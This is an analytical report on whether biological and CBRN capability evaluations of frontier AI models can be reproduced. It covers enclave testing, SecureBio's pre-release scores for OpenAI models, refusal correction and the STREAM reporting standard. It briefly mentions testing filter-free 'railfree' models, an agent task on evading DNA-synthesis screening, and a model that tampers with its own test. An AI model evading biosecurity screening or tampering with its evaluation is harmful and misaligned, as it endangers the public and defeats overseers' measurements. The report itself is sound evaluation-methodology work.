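An evaluator who receives only an aggregate score can't tell missing knowledge from a refusal, a badly formatted answer or a faulty answer key. AVERI's staff could look for these problems because they decrypted the model's replies and graded them themselves. Google could not, because it saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Google would have had no direct way to notice if AVERI graded a harmless reply as harmful. Outsiders can't check any of the grades either. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the work, which removes one source of bias but doesn't make the grading accurate.

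### The claim of under 5% overhead

Encryption slows the computer down. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5%, citing NVIDIA's 2023 article rather than their own measurement. The article's text doesn't give that percentage, but says that speed is close to normal when the amount of computation is large relative to the amount of input.

Other measurements vary. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that H100s produced 4–8% less output per second in confidential mode. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a loss of about 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters, but almost none for one with 70 billion.

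The test closest to the pilot, reported in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), used the same type of Google machine and found a larger effect. At the speeds measured under a steady load, a 7-billion-parameter model would take 18% longer to produce a given amount of text, and a 30-billion-parameter model would take 21% longer.

Software settings may explain some of the disagreement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports an overhead on NVIDIA's newer B200 processors of 1–3% with a well-configured system and 30–40% with standard software. Evaluators can therefore achieve an overhead below 5%, but should not assume it.

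The difference in speed matters little for an evaluation. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,010 open questions, the number in the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, ten times each and gets 1,000-token answers. At the speeds Wang, Waqas and Smith measured for the larger model, this would take about 3.4 hours in confidential mode and 2.8 hours without it. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing.

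### The 2024 pilot and NIST's blind tests

OpenMined had tried an earlier version in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of a confidential one, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. With five questions, one answer changes the score by 20 points, so the pilot could test only the procedure. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

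The 2026 pilot was a clear advance because it used material that both sides actually wanted to protect. But the older arrangement was safer in one respect, because its enclave was in the cloud of Microsoft, which owned the computer but was neither the evaluator nor the model's supplier.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, also tests models on data that their developers have not seen, but it relies on a trusted institution instead of an enclave shared by two parties. Data owners and developers submit their material to NIST, which runs the tests. NIST says in its *FAQs* that it will protect the material as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive information that is not classified.

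| | 2024 pilot | Gemini pilot | AITE at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One model |
| Test material | Five rows of public biology data | Private general safety prompts | Private data on quantum dots, genomics and video |
| Who runs the test | OpenMined and its partners, in Microsoft's cloud | The evaluator and Google, in Google's cloud | NIST |
| Published results | Timings | None | Scores |

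AITE has no CBRN test either. Its genomics task, like the other two, involves analysing images. But the arrangement helps with repetition, because NIST can run the same data again and its staff can look at the questions and answers together when a score seems wrong. In its *Overview & Road Map*, NIST (2026) also promises to publish measures of uncertainty with the scores. The *FAQs* warn that results may not carry over to new data and tasks, which is a problem of item variance.

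The disadvantage is that both sides have to give their material to a third party. A developer may not want to do this before release, and a foreign government may not want to share weapons questions with a US agency. An enclave suits parties who can't agree on a third party to hold both sets of material.

### What a large CBRN suite would need

The pilot's model fitted on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors. NVIDIA's protected mode for H100s covers up to eight and leaves the links between them unencrypted to improve speed, according to NVIDIA's *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability*. The newer B200 and B300 systems encrypt the links between up to eight processors, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The largest models may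 need several machines, and the 2024 pilot's researchers warn that the timing of messages between processors could then leak information about the model.

Agent tasks would also need their tools inside the enclave. Both sides would have to review each tool, such as a robot simulator or a sequence database, as part of the software. Agents could not download data freely during a run, because an open connection could leak the questions. Putting a fixed copy of each database in the enclave would solve this and keep the databases the same between tests.

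Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could detect a model that tampers with its own test, because the software's hash would change and the enclave would stop. But as they describe it, the chip hashes each layer of software when it loads. To catch a later change, the enclave would have to keep hashing the software while the model worked.

Written answers are also hard to grade inside the enclave. Experts can grade them only if the answers leave it, as they did in AVERI's run, and the evaluator then has to store hazardous text safely. An automated grader could run inside the enclave, but it would need extra memory, and someone would still have to compare its grades with experts' grades.

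The two sides would also have to agree on whether the company's filters are on. The signed record should include this setting, along with the prompt, tools, token limit and sampling settings. Both sides could publish commitments to the weights and questions in advance, and the enclave could confirm that the uploaded files match.

Most of the effort goes into agreements and code review, so the parties should approve all the runs they need at once. Ten runs would then require hardly more negotiation than one. If the approved code also returned a result for every item in every run, the evaluator could calculate how closely the results of a later test should match these.

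## An outside assessment before release: SecureBio and OpenAI's models

Outside evaluators rarely have access to an enclave. Most test a model through the developer's interface, and the developer decides which version they get, for how long and with which filters. SecureBio tested two OpenAI models this way before release and has published both assessments. One model was GPT-5.5, which it tested from 2 to 9 April 2026. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations on 26 June.

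### Access, tests and scores

OpenAI gave SecureBio two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, meaning copies of the weights saved at different points in development. The filter that blocks hazardous biology requests was off, though the model itself could still refuse them. SecureBio ran its four question sets only on the later checkpoint, with reasoning effort set to "xhigh".

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for what SecureBio understood to be the representative launch candidate, again with the filter off. SecureBio also had a "railfree" version of this checkpoint, without the filter or the model's trained tendency to refuse.

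Three other question sets accompany the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers standard laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that experts consider a high concern for misuse. World-Class Bio (WCB) has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio ran each set at least ten times on GPT-5.5. The scores are in percent.

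| Test | GPT-5.5, later checkpoint | Share GPT-5.5 refused | GPT-5.6 Sol, best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0 ± 0.3 | 0 | 53.5 |
| MBCT | 56.2 ± 0.5 | 0 | 60.0 |
| HPCT | 64.7 ± 0.2 | 0.1 | 68.4 |
| WCB | 53.2 ± 0.6 | 4.9 | 68.3 |

The Sol scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the score from SecureBio's strongest configuration for each test. Like Meta's best-prompt scores, they are probably slightly inflated.

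The ± figures can only measure variation between runs, because variation between questions alone would give a standard error of about 2.6 points on the VCT and nearly 5 on WCB.

SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 on agent tasks, running each ABC-Bench task ten times and each of the nine tasks in ABLE, a protein-design suite, at least 20 times. For Sol, it added ReproBAIT, in which an agent rebuilds a biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

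The hardest part of the GPT-5.5 assessment to repeat would be the open conversations, in which three experienced biologists spent about 22 hours with the two checkpoints. These conversations revealed behaviour that a scored test could easily miss. In one case, the model misread a publication and defended its reading until the expert pointed out the error. But three other biologists would ask different questions, and nobody could calculate how much to expect their judgements to differ.

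### Correcting scores for refusals

GPT-5.5 answered almost every question in the four sets, but some of the models SecureBio compared it with refused many. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the MBCT questions and over 90% of the HPCT questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the HPCT questions. To avoid counting refusals as wrong answers, SecureBio uses a refusal-corrected score, the share of answered questions that the model got right.

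Suppose a model refuses 60% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right. Its raw score is 0.4 × 70% = 28%, and its corrected score is 70%. The score it would have got by answering everything depends on the refused questions. If r is the share refused, c the corrected score and q the share of refused questions that the model could have answered correctly, that score is

(1 − r)c + rq

| Success on the refused questions (q) | Score if the model had answered everything |
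|---|---|
| 0% | 28% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 88% |

The correction is right only when q equals c, that is, when the refused questions are as hard for the model as the others. There is little reason to expect this, because models refuse the questions that look most hazardous. The corrected score is too high if those questions need specialist knowledge that the model lacks, and too low if they concern well-known pathogens with a large literature.

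On WCB, refusals make it unclear which model would score higher if both answered every question. GPT-5.4 had a corrected score of 57.2% and refused about 16% of the time, so it could have scored anywhere from 48% to 64% had it answered everything. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint would have scored between about 51% and 58%, whether or not its 53.2% is already corrected for refusals. GPT-5.4 is ahead on corrected scores but behind if refusals count as failures.

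OpenAI handles refusals differently on one of its own tests, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It reports one score as graded and another that counts every refusal or evasive answer as a success. GPT-5.4 scored 65% and 83.8%, below and above OpenAI's 80% threshold. If all the refusals had scored zero in the first figure, SecureBio's correction would give almost exactly 80%. The higher figure is the right one for ruling out a danger because it cannot understate the model's ability. It becomes uninformative when refusals are common, because a model that refused 90% of a test would score at least 90%.

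Refusals on agent tasks were harder to score, because the model sometimes declined and then helped anyway. In the first ABLE task, GPT-5.5 made a refusal statement in every run but still earned points, because the "alternative" it offered met many of the criteria. SecureBio's correction drops every run that contains a refusal statement, even if the model then helped. This removes all the runs for that task, although the raw score shows that the model could do part of the work. Elsewhere in ABLE, the correction leaves only a few runs. If 18 out of 20 runs contained refusals and the other two succeeded, the true success rate on runs without refusals could be as low as 22%, at 95% confidence.

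The railfree version avoids most of these problems. On an ABC-Bench task about getting past DNA suppliers' screening, Sol's launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree version set a new record. An evaluator with access only to the launch candidate would have had no result. Where no railfree version exists, a fairer comparison would use only the questions both models answered. With ten runs per question, evaluators can keep a question that a model refuses only some of the time and score it on the remaining runs.

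### Two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio and OpenAI each published a virology score for Sol. SecureBio's best was 53.5% on the 322 questions of the VCT. OpenAI reported 55.5% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Both gave credit only for answers that picked out every true statement and no false one.

The two sets of questions were not quite the same. If they had been, chance would be unlikely to explain the whole gap. Two points would be about twice the standard error, even if OpenAI had run the test only once, assuming Sol varied between runs as little as GPT-5.5 did. If OpenAI's 350 questions include all 322 in the VCT, Sol would have needed to get almost 80% of the other 28 right to account for the difference. If the two sets have no questions in common, the standard error of the difference could be nearly 4 points, and chance alone could explain the gap.

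The configurations may have differed too. SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints and ran Sol both with and without the Codex scaffold, but it does not report the reasoning effort in its summary. OpenAI tried several levels of effort and various ways of getting the best performance out of its models. Any of these differences could change a score by two points.

The gap does not affect OpenAI's decision, because its threshold for this test is 31%. It matters more for tracking progress, because SecureBio measured a gain of only 1.5 points on the VCT from GPT-5.5 to Sol, less than the difference between the two organisations' scores for Sol. Anyone who compared SecureBio's score for one model with OpenAI's score for the next could easily infer progress that had not happened or miss real progress.

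### The checkpoint and the released model

OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.5 that the checkpoints SecureBio tested "differ slightly from the deployed model". SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the deployed model and report any differences.

A later figure suggests that the difference, or something else in the set-up, may not have been slight. SecureBio reported in April that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 53.2% on WCB. In the system card for Sol, OpenAI gives SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5 on the same test as 59.7%. The rise of 6.5 points is about ten times the ± figure in the April report. Refusals alone cannot account for it, because the checkpoint would score only about 58% even if every refused answer were counted as correct.

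The second figure may come from the released model, a different scaffold or a revised grader. The scaffold seems the least likely, since Sol scored about 68% both with and without Codex. Neither SecureBio's summary nor the system card explains the change. Sol's improvement on WCB is about 9 points if the later GPT-5.5 figure is the baseline and about 15 if the earlier one is.

A model can also change after release while keeping its name. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so two models with that name were in use at once. SecureBio had tested a launch candidate for its June report. Unless that candidate was identical to the July version, SecureBio had tested neither model.

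The public also gets the model with its filters on, so after Sol's limited release SecureBio ran BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses high-risk prompts and answers safe ones. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of the safe ones. SecureBio had earlier run the same test on GPT-5.5 with its filter off and compared the result with GPT-5.4's score with its filter on. It rightly concluded that this comparison did not clearly show how GPT-5.5 would behave once released.

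### What a second evaluator would need

To confirm SecureBio's GPT-5.5 scores, a second evaluator would need the same checkpoint, confirmed by a hash of its weights. OpenAI would have to keep that checkpoint and reopen access to it, since SecureBio's access ended after eight days. The second evaluator would also need the questions, the grading rubric, the reasoning effort, the scaffold and tools, the filter settings, and the rule for deciding what counts as a refusal. Results for each question would help show where any scores disagree.

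NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) aims to define a list of this kind for biology. NTI, a security non-profit, convenes the group with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, and SecureBio provides technical input. The group's members work for evaluators in China, the EU, the UK and the US. NTI gives the example of a model run at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort, a setting that can change the score but evaluators do not always report. The group will use only public information, so it can say what a repeat test should hold constant but cannot supply the private questions needed to run it.

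Better reporting would help make sense of the other outside test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI also gave the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in a launch version and a version with fewer refusals. CAISI found no sign of a broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security, whereas SecureBio had measured its highest VCT score ever. CAISI assessed whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios and compared it with a version of GPT-5 without refusals. SecureBio compared the model's scores on fixed questions with those of released models. These differences may explain why the findings look inconsistent. They also mean that CAISI's work provides a second opinion on the risk but does not check SecureBio's numbers.

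An outsider can repeat a biology test when the questions are available. The UK AI Security Institute's *LABBench2*, a version of a general biology benchmark, lists its own results next to those in the original report. In three of the comparisons, all with GPT-5.2, the two scores differed by 2 to 4 points, less than one standard error each time. This is encouraging, though the standard errors appear to include variation between questions, which makes them too wide for judging a rerun.

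### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a standard, AEF-1, for their work. SecureBio helped develop the standard and has published an account of how it applies each part.

| Subject | What SecureBio does under AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| Access | Asks for a version close to the one planned for release and for one without filters or safety training; reports what it got and whether that was enough |
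| Conflicts of interest | Takes no money that depends on the results; gives developers no control over its research; discloses funding |
| Autonomy | Chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the public report |
| Transparency | Publishes results, settings, scaffolds, tools and the dates of access |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous material and says whether this affects the conclusions |

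Under its own additional rules, SecureBio keeps some questions in a holdout set that it shares with nobody, and regularly checks whether models do worse on these than on the rest. A gap would suggest that a model had trained on the shared questions. SecureBio also puts marker strings in its tests so it can search for leaks. It bars developers from training on the questions and withholds the answers to tests it runs on their behalf. It publishes its own report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, and corrects any mistakes it finds in its report.

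A separate report is useful because developers choose what to quote. OpenAI's card for Sol lists four SecureBio scores as coming from the strongest configurations, but doesn't identify which configuration produced each one. SecureBio's summary reports that the launch candidate beat every earlier model on three of the four question sets, and gives the candidate's approximate scores without Codex on those three. Readers need both documents to work out what a score refers to.

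These rules are SecureBio's description of its own conduct, and it helped write the standard it follows. Two of its staff also worked on the reporting standard for developers that *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Running such tests helps people know what a standard should require, but someone else should check whether they meet it.

### Money and permission to publish

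SecureBio asks companies to cover the costs of some assessments and takes no money for others. It promises to disclose the funding in every public report. The summary of the Sol assessment doesn't mention funding, so a reader would have to look for the disclosure in the full technical report.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that donations have kept outside assessment going but are too small and unpredictable to support it at scale. It proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. Evaluators would then no longer depend on payment from the company whose model they were testing, but they would still need that company to give them access. A developer embarrassed by an evaluator's report could decline to invite that evaluator to test its next model, and only guaranteed access would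 remove that pressure.

Publication terms can differ even for the same model. METR (2026), which measures how well AI agents handle long software tasks, also tested Sol before release and had access to a railfree version. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed these terms, so readers can take them into account, but they cannot tell whether the approval process changed anything. SecureBio also shows its reports to developers in advance, but under its own rules developers may only flag confidential business information and cannot remove unfavourable findings.

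### A second opinion on private questions

SecureBio's questions are private, so few people can check them. SecureBio can detect a leak by comparing results on its holdout and shared questions, but this comparison cannot reveal a fault in both sets, such as a grader that is too generous. OpenAI can run the virology questions it holds, but it has an interest in the result.

Few evaluators would want SecureBio to publish everything. UK AISI summarises its Canadian counterpart's case for combining openness about aims and methods with "selective disclosure", which keeps CBRN datasets private. But openness about methods alone does not make results comparable. The Frontier Model Forum notes that results are hard to compare because assessors, lacking technical standards, structure their research in different ways.

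SecureBio reports only overall scores, so that developers cannot tune a model to particular questions. This conflicts with the case for publishing the result for each question under a code. Codes would hide the questions from the public, but a developer whose servers ran the test may have logged the prompts and their order. It might then match the codes to the questions and learn which answers were right. SecureBio could avoid this by giving the results for each question to another evaluator instead of publishing them.

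It could also share a sample of the questions. Suppose a government institute received a random 100 of the 322 VCT questions, along with SecureBio's results on them, and ran the questions ten times on the same checkpoint. If GPT-5.5's answers varied as little as SecureBio's ± figure implies, the two scores should be within about 1.5 points of each other 95% of the time. A larger gap would suggest a difference in configuration or grading. The institute's virologists could also check the answer key for these 100 questions for mistakes, which can't be found by rerunning the test.

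## The STREAM standard and what developers report

Few outsiders can rerun a developer's private tests, so most have to judge a result from the model report alone. STREAM, a standard from August 2025, lists what a model report should contain when it presents chemical or biological benchmark results. Seven of its eight writers came from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and the policy organisation GovAI, and the other worked independently. McCaslin and colleagues started from a checklist one of them had used to analyse CBRN test reports, and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

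### Six categories and 28 criteria

| Category | Criteria | What the model report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat that the test relates to, the scores that would show or rule out a dangerous capability, and an example item |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the items, the origin of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
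| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and settings |
| Model performance | 3 | The score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or a reason for leaving them out and another comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time for review, and any disagreements |

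No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones, and neither set applies to a multiple-choice test. Three of the baseline criteria apply if the developer has human scores, and the other two apply if it doesn't. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline therefore has 20 criteria to meet, while an open-ended test with an automated grader and a human baseline has 23.

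Each criterion has a minimum requirement and some further ones. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point if it also meets all or most of the others. The information has to be in the model report itself. A developer that uses WMDP but leaves out the number of questions gets no credit for that detail, even though readers can find it in WMDP's own paper. This rule is convenient for readers, but a low score doesn't always mean that the information is secret.

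### The criteria that matter for a repeat

The developer must state how many different items the model answered. If these were only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating the full test's length and explaining how the developer chose the items. Without this information, an outsider with the whole test might choose a harder or easier set.

STREAM requires a report to state whether the developer tested the version of the model it released. If the developer tested only another version, full credit requires an estimate of how the two differ in capability, and McCaslin and colleagues accept a brief description in words. OpenAI's remark that SecureBio's GPT-5.5 checkpoints differed slightly from the released model nearly meets this requirement, but SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5 on one test later rose by 6.5 points without explanation. Scores for both versions on the same test would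 be far more useful than a description.

The elicitation criterion covers what the developer did to get the model's best performance. The minimum is a list of the methods, including prompts, tools, the scaffold and how the developer chose among several answers. Full credit also requires the sampling settings, the token limit and, if possible, example prompts. The number of attempts per question can greatly affect the score. In one of STREAM's sample answers, the developer generates five responses per question and keeps the one with the highest score. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt at every question would score 83% by that method and 30% with one attempt. An outsider who made one attempt per question, unaware that the developer had made five, would wrongly conclude that the result was irreproducible.

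When people grade the answers, the report should state how many graders there were, what qualifications they had, whether they knew whose answers they were grading, how closely they agreed and how the developer settled disagreements. When a language model grades the answers, the report should name the model, describe its instructions and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts or another automated grader.

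A developer can fully meet the last requirement by reporting a rank correlation. STREAM's sample answer gives a correlation of about 0.8 between an automated grader and three experts. But a rank correlation doesn't show whether a grader gives every answer too many points. The grader that Jin and colleagues used for resistance scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the experts, yet it scored nearly 24 points higher than they did. A report should therefore also give the average difference between the grader's scores and the experts', especially when the developer compares the model's score with a threshold.

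STREAM requires developers to report uncertainty with at least a confidence interval or a standard error, and gives full credit only if they also report the number of runs. For someone repeating the evaluation, it would make more sense to require the number of runs first. A reader can calculate an upper limit on the standard error of a pass-or-fail test from the score and the number of items, but cannot work out how many times the developer ran it.

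STREAM also does not require developers to state whether an interval covers run-to-run variance, item variance or both, and its own sample answers show why this matters. One gives an invented model a score of 47.3%, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten runs. Another gives the same score a standard deviation of 8.2 points, presumably between runs. Run-to-run variance alone would then produce a margin of 1.96 × 8.2/√10, or 5.1 points, which is almost exactly the printed margin of 5.2, so the interval seems to leave out item variance. A third sample answer has the same score and interval but only five runs, which would make the margin 7.2 points.

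Human baselines need to be reported as carefully as model scores. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, what resources they could use, and their scores with uncertainty estimates. Reports must also disclose any difference between the human test and the model's, such as letting experts answer only questions in their own field.

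A report with full marks on STREAM might not let others repeat the evaluation, because none of the criteria requires results for each item, details of the serving software or a promise to keep the tested version available. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not be enough to reproduce an evaluation if the model, scaffold or questions are private.

### What the score leaves out

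STREAM rates how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could run a poor test, such as ten easy questions with errors in the answer key, and earn full marks by describing it completely. Readers could then see that the test was poor. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

The total is also a poor guide to whether anyone could repeat the test, because every criterion carries the same weight. A forecast of the model's future performance counts as much as a full account of the prompts and settings. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any criterion, which avoids the weighting problem but puts nearly all reports in the same class. A list of the relevant criteria a report meets would be more useful to someone trying to repeat the test.

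Developers don't lose points for leaving sensitive details out of a model report, such as the methods they used to get around their own safeguards, if they have shown those details to an independent party like a government AI institute. The report must say that the developer shared this specific information, and the independent party must provide a statement about it, which STREAM calls an attestation.

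The value of an attestation depends on what the independent party did. An institute can confirm that the prompts were sensible by reading them, but to confirm the score it would have to run at least some of the questions, which STREAM does not require. A useful attestation would therefore state what the institute read, what it ran and how far its result was from the developer's.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to make the criteria clear enough for different readers to reach the same verdict. Five people used a late draft of the criteria to score two model reports, and the researchers then revised the wording. They do not report how closely the five agreed, although they expect developers to report that figure for human graders.

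### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have followed it.

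For most tests, two of the researchers assessed every criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the differences and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report. They sent their conclusions to the companies and considered any objections before finishing. The paper gives no figure for how often the separate assessments agreed.

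For some of the tests, the table shows how many applicable criteria each met at least in part. The figures for Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the highest for any test in those models' reports.

| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long written answers about biological risk | 8 of 22 |
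| Claude 4 | Questions from LAB-Bench, a general biology benchmark | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | An early version of the VCT, and WMDP | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues also took the best example of each criterion from any of the three reports. Together, these examples met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full. Much of what was missing from one report therefore appeared in another. On the VCT, for example, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

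No report met the other seven criteria. The researchers highlight three of them: an example question, a full description of the elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion about risk. Of the three, the missing elicitation details are the biggest obstacle to reproducing an evaluation, because an outsider can't set up the same test without them.

OpenAI's VCT result for o3 shows how much one setting can matter. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models with the method it recommends, in which the model has to identify every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, but it could not have mentioned the difference because SecureBio published its recommendation after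 the o3 report. A reader who compared o3's two scores without noticing the change of format would have thought the model had got 15 points worse.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of six tests, and the differences on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error. The experts took a harder version of the VCT than Gemini did, as the researchers note, so the experts' score on that test is not a useful baseline.

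Anthropic's report briefly described the subject of a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. The number of questions does help readers judge how precise a score is. A score of 50% from one run of 33 questions has a standard error of 8.7 percentage points as an estimate of the model's performance on questions of that kind.

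### Two model reports from 2026

Reed and colleagues thought reports had become more detailed over time, but they covered no reports after June 2025. OpenAI's June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol meets some but not all of the criteria that matter for repeating an evaluation.

The card gives the number of virology questions and the rule for scoring them, which meets STREAM's minimum for both items and format. It does not explain how OpenAI's 350 questions relate to the 322 in the VCT. That information would have helped to explain the two-point gap between OpenAI's and SecureBio's scores for Sol.

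STREAM requires a model version label for every test. The card misses this minimum because it doesn't link SecureBio's four scores to particular configurations. Someone repeating these tests would not know whether to run the launch candidate or the railfree version.

OpenAI's general description of elicitation might earn half a point under STREAM, but an outsider would need the settings behind each published score to reproduce the results. OpenAI reports refusals better, because it scores its troubleshooting questions both with and without credit for refusals, so readers can see how much refusals affect the score.

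Meta's 2026 report on its Code World Model is stronger on settings and uncertainty. Meta gives the token limit, the sampling method and how it chose the system prompt. The report's intervals meet STREAM's minimum for uncertainty. It also explains what the intervals cover, which is more than STREAM requires, although separate figures for the two kinds of variation would have been better.

Outsiders can repeat the WMDP part of the evaluation without anyone's permission, because Meta published the model's weights and the WMDP questions are public. They would need permission to repeat the report's private tests, however well Meta describes them.

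Meta justifies release by comparing its model with three other open models. When a developer of a less advanced model has no human baseline, STREAM accepts a comparison with a higher-scoring frontier model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each new model only has to be no more dangerous than some existing one, and the existing ones keep improving, the accepted level of danger rises without anyone having decided that it should. An outsider might reproduce every score in Meta's comparison and still not know whether all four models were already too capable.

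### What other guides require

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests that a program or language model grades, but not agent tasks or uplift studies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by how widely developers should share it.

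| | Repeated runs | Uncertainty | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | State the number of runs | Give an interval or standard error | Show withheld details to an independent party to get credit for them |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Run each item several times and record the number | Give standard errors or intervals | No duty on developers |
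| Frontier Model Forum | No rule | Mention concerns about statistical power | Share some details with trusted experts |

All three are voluntary. The network's document is the most useful for anyone planning to repeat a test, because it covers how to run the test as well as how to report it. Evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's answers and the automated grader's decisions, and record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the evaluation code. With these records, a later evaluator can look for the cause of a difference in results.

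Reporting the best result from several prompts inflates scores. To avoid this, the network also recommends that evaluators choose prompts and settings on one part of the test and calculate the final score on another. As a rule of thumb, the document suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This works well for a large public benchmark but makes the score on a small CBRN test less precise. With 322 items, only 64 to 97 would remain for the final score. At a score of 45%, the standard error from a single run would rise from 2.8 points to between 5 and 6. A CBRN evaluator would do better to tune on separate practice questions and keep the whole test for the final score.

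The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends checking that early results roughly match the developer's published scores and investigating large differences, because providers sometimes serve a model in a degraded form, for example at lower numerical precision. This will catch a broken set-up, but the suggested exploratory set has only two to five items, so the check can detect only gross failures. It could also make a repeat less independent, because an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when the score differs from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. Applying the same checks to every run, whatever the score, would reduce this bias.

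The network built on NIST's AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated testing from January 2026. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes the guide as voluntary and took comments on the draft until 31 March. The network's document still cited the initial public draft in July, so the guide was probably not final by then. A related report, AI 800-3 by Keller and colleagues, gives statistical methods for separating item variance from run-to-run variance.

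Neither the network's document nor the January draft covers uplift studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide to these on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term. STREAM's advice on uplift studies is only preliminary. It refers to some existing rules from medicine and social science, but consists mostly of problems and recommendations that McCaslin and colleagues drew from interviews with people who have run such studies. Many of them doubted that writing an attack plan is a good substitute for a realistic task. Their doubts are a reason for caution about the Amazon and Nemesys study, even if another team could repeat it precisely.

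According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that the results hold outside the test. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes its own evaluation duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models whether they sign or not. A developer that had run a test once could describe it fully under STREAM, but would find it hard to demonstrate that the result was reproducible.

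### The case for secrecy

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two dangers in publishing details of biological tests: the information might help someone cause harm, or the publication might draw attention to a threat that few people had considered. In its brief, the Forum therefore recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that it is safe to do so.

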